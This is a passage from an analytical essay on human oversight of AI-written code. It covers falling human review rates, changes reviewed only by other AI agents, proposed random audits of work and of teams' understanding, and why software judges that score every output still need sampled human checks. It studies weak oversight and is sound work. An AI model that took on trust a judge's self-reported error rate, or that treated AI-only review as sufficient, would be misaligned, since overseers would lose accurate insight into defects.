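People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show how many. Overall waiting times peaked in 2025 and then fell because more changes skipped thorough human review, which remained slow.

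The share of changes that developers reversed stayed the same, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have noticed broken features and reversed the changes that caused them. He and colleagues also found no surge of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, although they could not see whether a fix involved the same files.

A steady reversal rate is much weaker evidence about less visible faults. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Unexploited security holes will not appear in the figures, nor will code that works today but is hard to modify next year. A steady rate also means more failures as the number of changes grows. At 1%, developers reverse 10 of 1,000 changes but 31 of 3,100.

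The company could learn more from a random sample of the changes that software alone had approved. If experienced developers read 300 of them closely and found no serious defect, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all such changes contained a serious defect they would have recognised.

Records from open-source projects suggest that people often don't review code changes written by AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Some of these proposals were never merged, and a project's maintainers may read a change without recording it, so the share that people ignored is uncertain.

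Bodkin and colleagues studied only merged changes in projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the calculation gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. The review rate was lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, mostly through automation. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout the study.

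By June 2026, human reviewers were also writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Larger code changes may explain part of the drop, since a reviewer with one general objection writes one comment whether the change has 50 lines or 500. A recorded human review may also rely heavily on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own.

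Bodkin and colleagues propose using samples to check whether people understand the work, as well as to check what the AI wrote. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a team cannot explain a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece it cannot explain. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. No AI company has yet tried the scheme, and the grading would need testing because auditors may disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation.

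### Does scoring everything make sampling obsolete?

Companies that sell automated scoring argue that nobody needs to sample once software can grade every item. Their strongest point is that checking everything can remove far more errors. In the earlier example, 4,000 of 100,000 outputs were bad. People who check a random 1,000 will find and fix about 40. A software judge that catches 75% of bad outputs will find 3,000, and it can stop them before they reach anyone. It can also compare small groups, such as customers in one town, that would have only a handful of items in a modest human sample.

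The argument fails for measurement. The judge's results would show an error rate of 3%, with almost no margin of error, when the true rate was 4%. Grading every item removes sampling risk but leaves non-sampling risk, as it did when auditors began to test whole ledgers. Finding the one-point gap requires comparing the judge's labels with more reliable ones, and people can seldom label everything. Pinterest's judge labels posts a hundred times faster than people do, yet the company still uses sampling to choose which posts the judge labels and to check those labels.

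Claims about automated code review did poorly in one independent test. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) responds to industry reports that 80% of changes receive no human comments once AI review is turned on. Among 3,109 changes written by AI agents, developers merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The researchers also examined 98 AI-reviewed changes that developers had closed without merging. In 60% of them, at most three in ten of the AI's comments were useful. The merge rates are weaker evidence than the comments, because maintainers may not review changes they never wanted.

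Buyers of such a system should ask how many bad items it misses, but when errors are rare, even a good human-checked sample may not be enough to find out. When 4% of outputs are bad, a random 1,000 contains about 40 bad ones. If the judge caught 30 of these, its true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. When one output in 1,000 is bad, the same sample contains about one, which is too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate. The buyer can add known bad outputs to the stream, as the Welsh laboratories did with abnormal smears, and count how many the judge catches. But this tests only the kinds of failure someone has already thought of.
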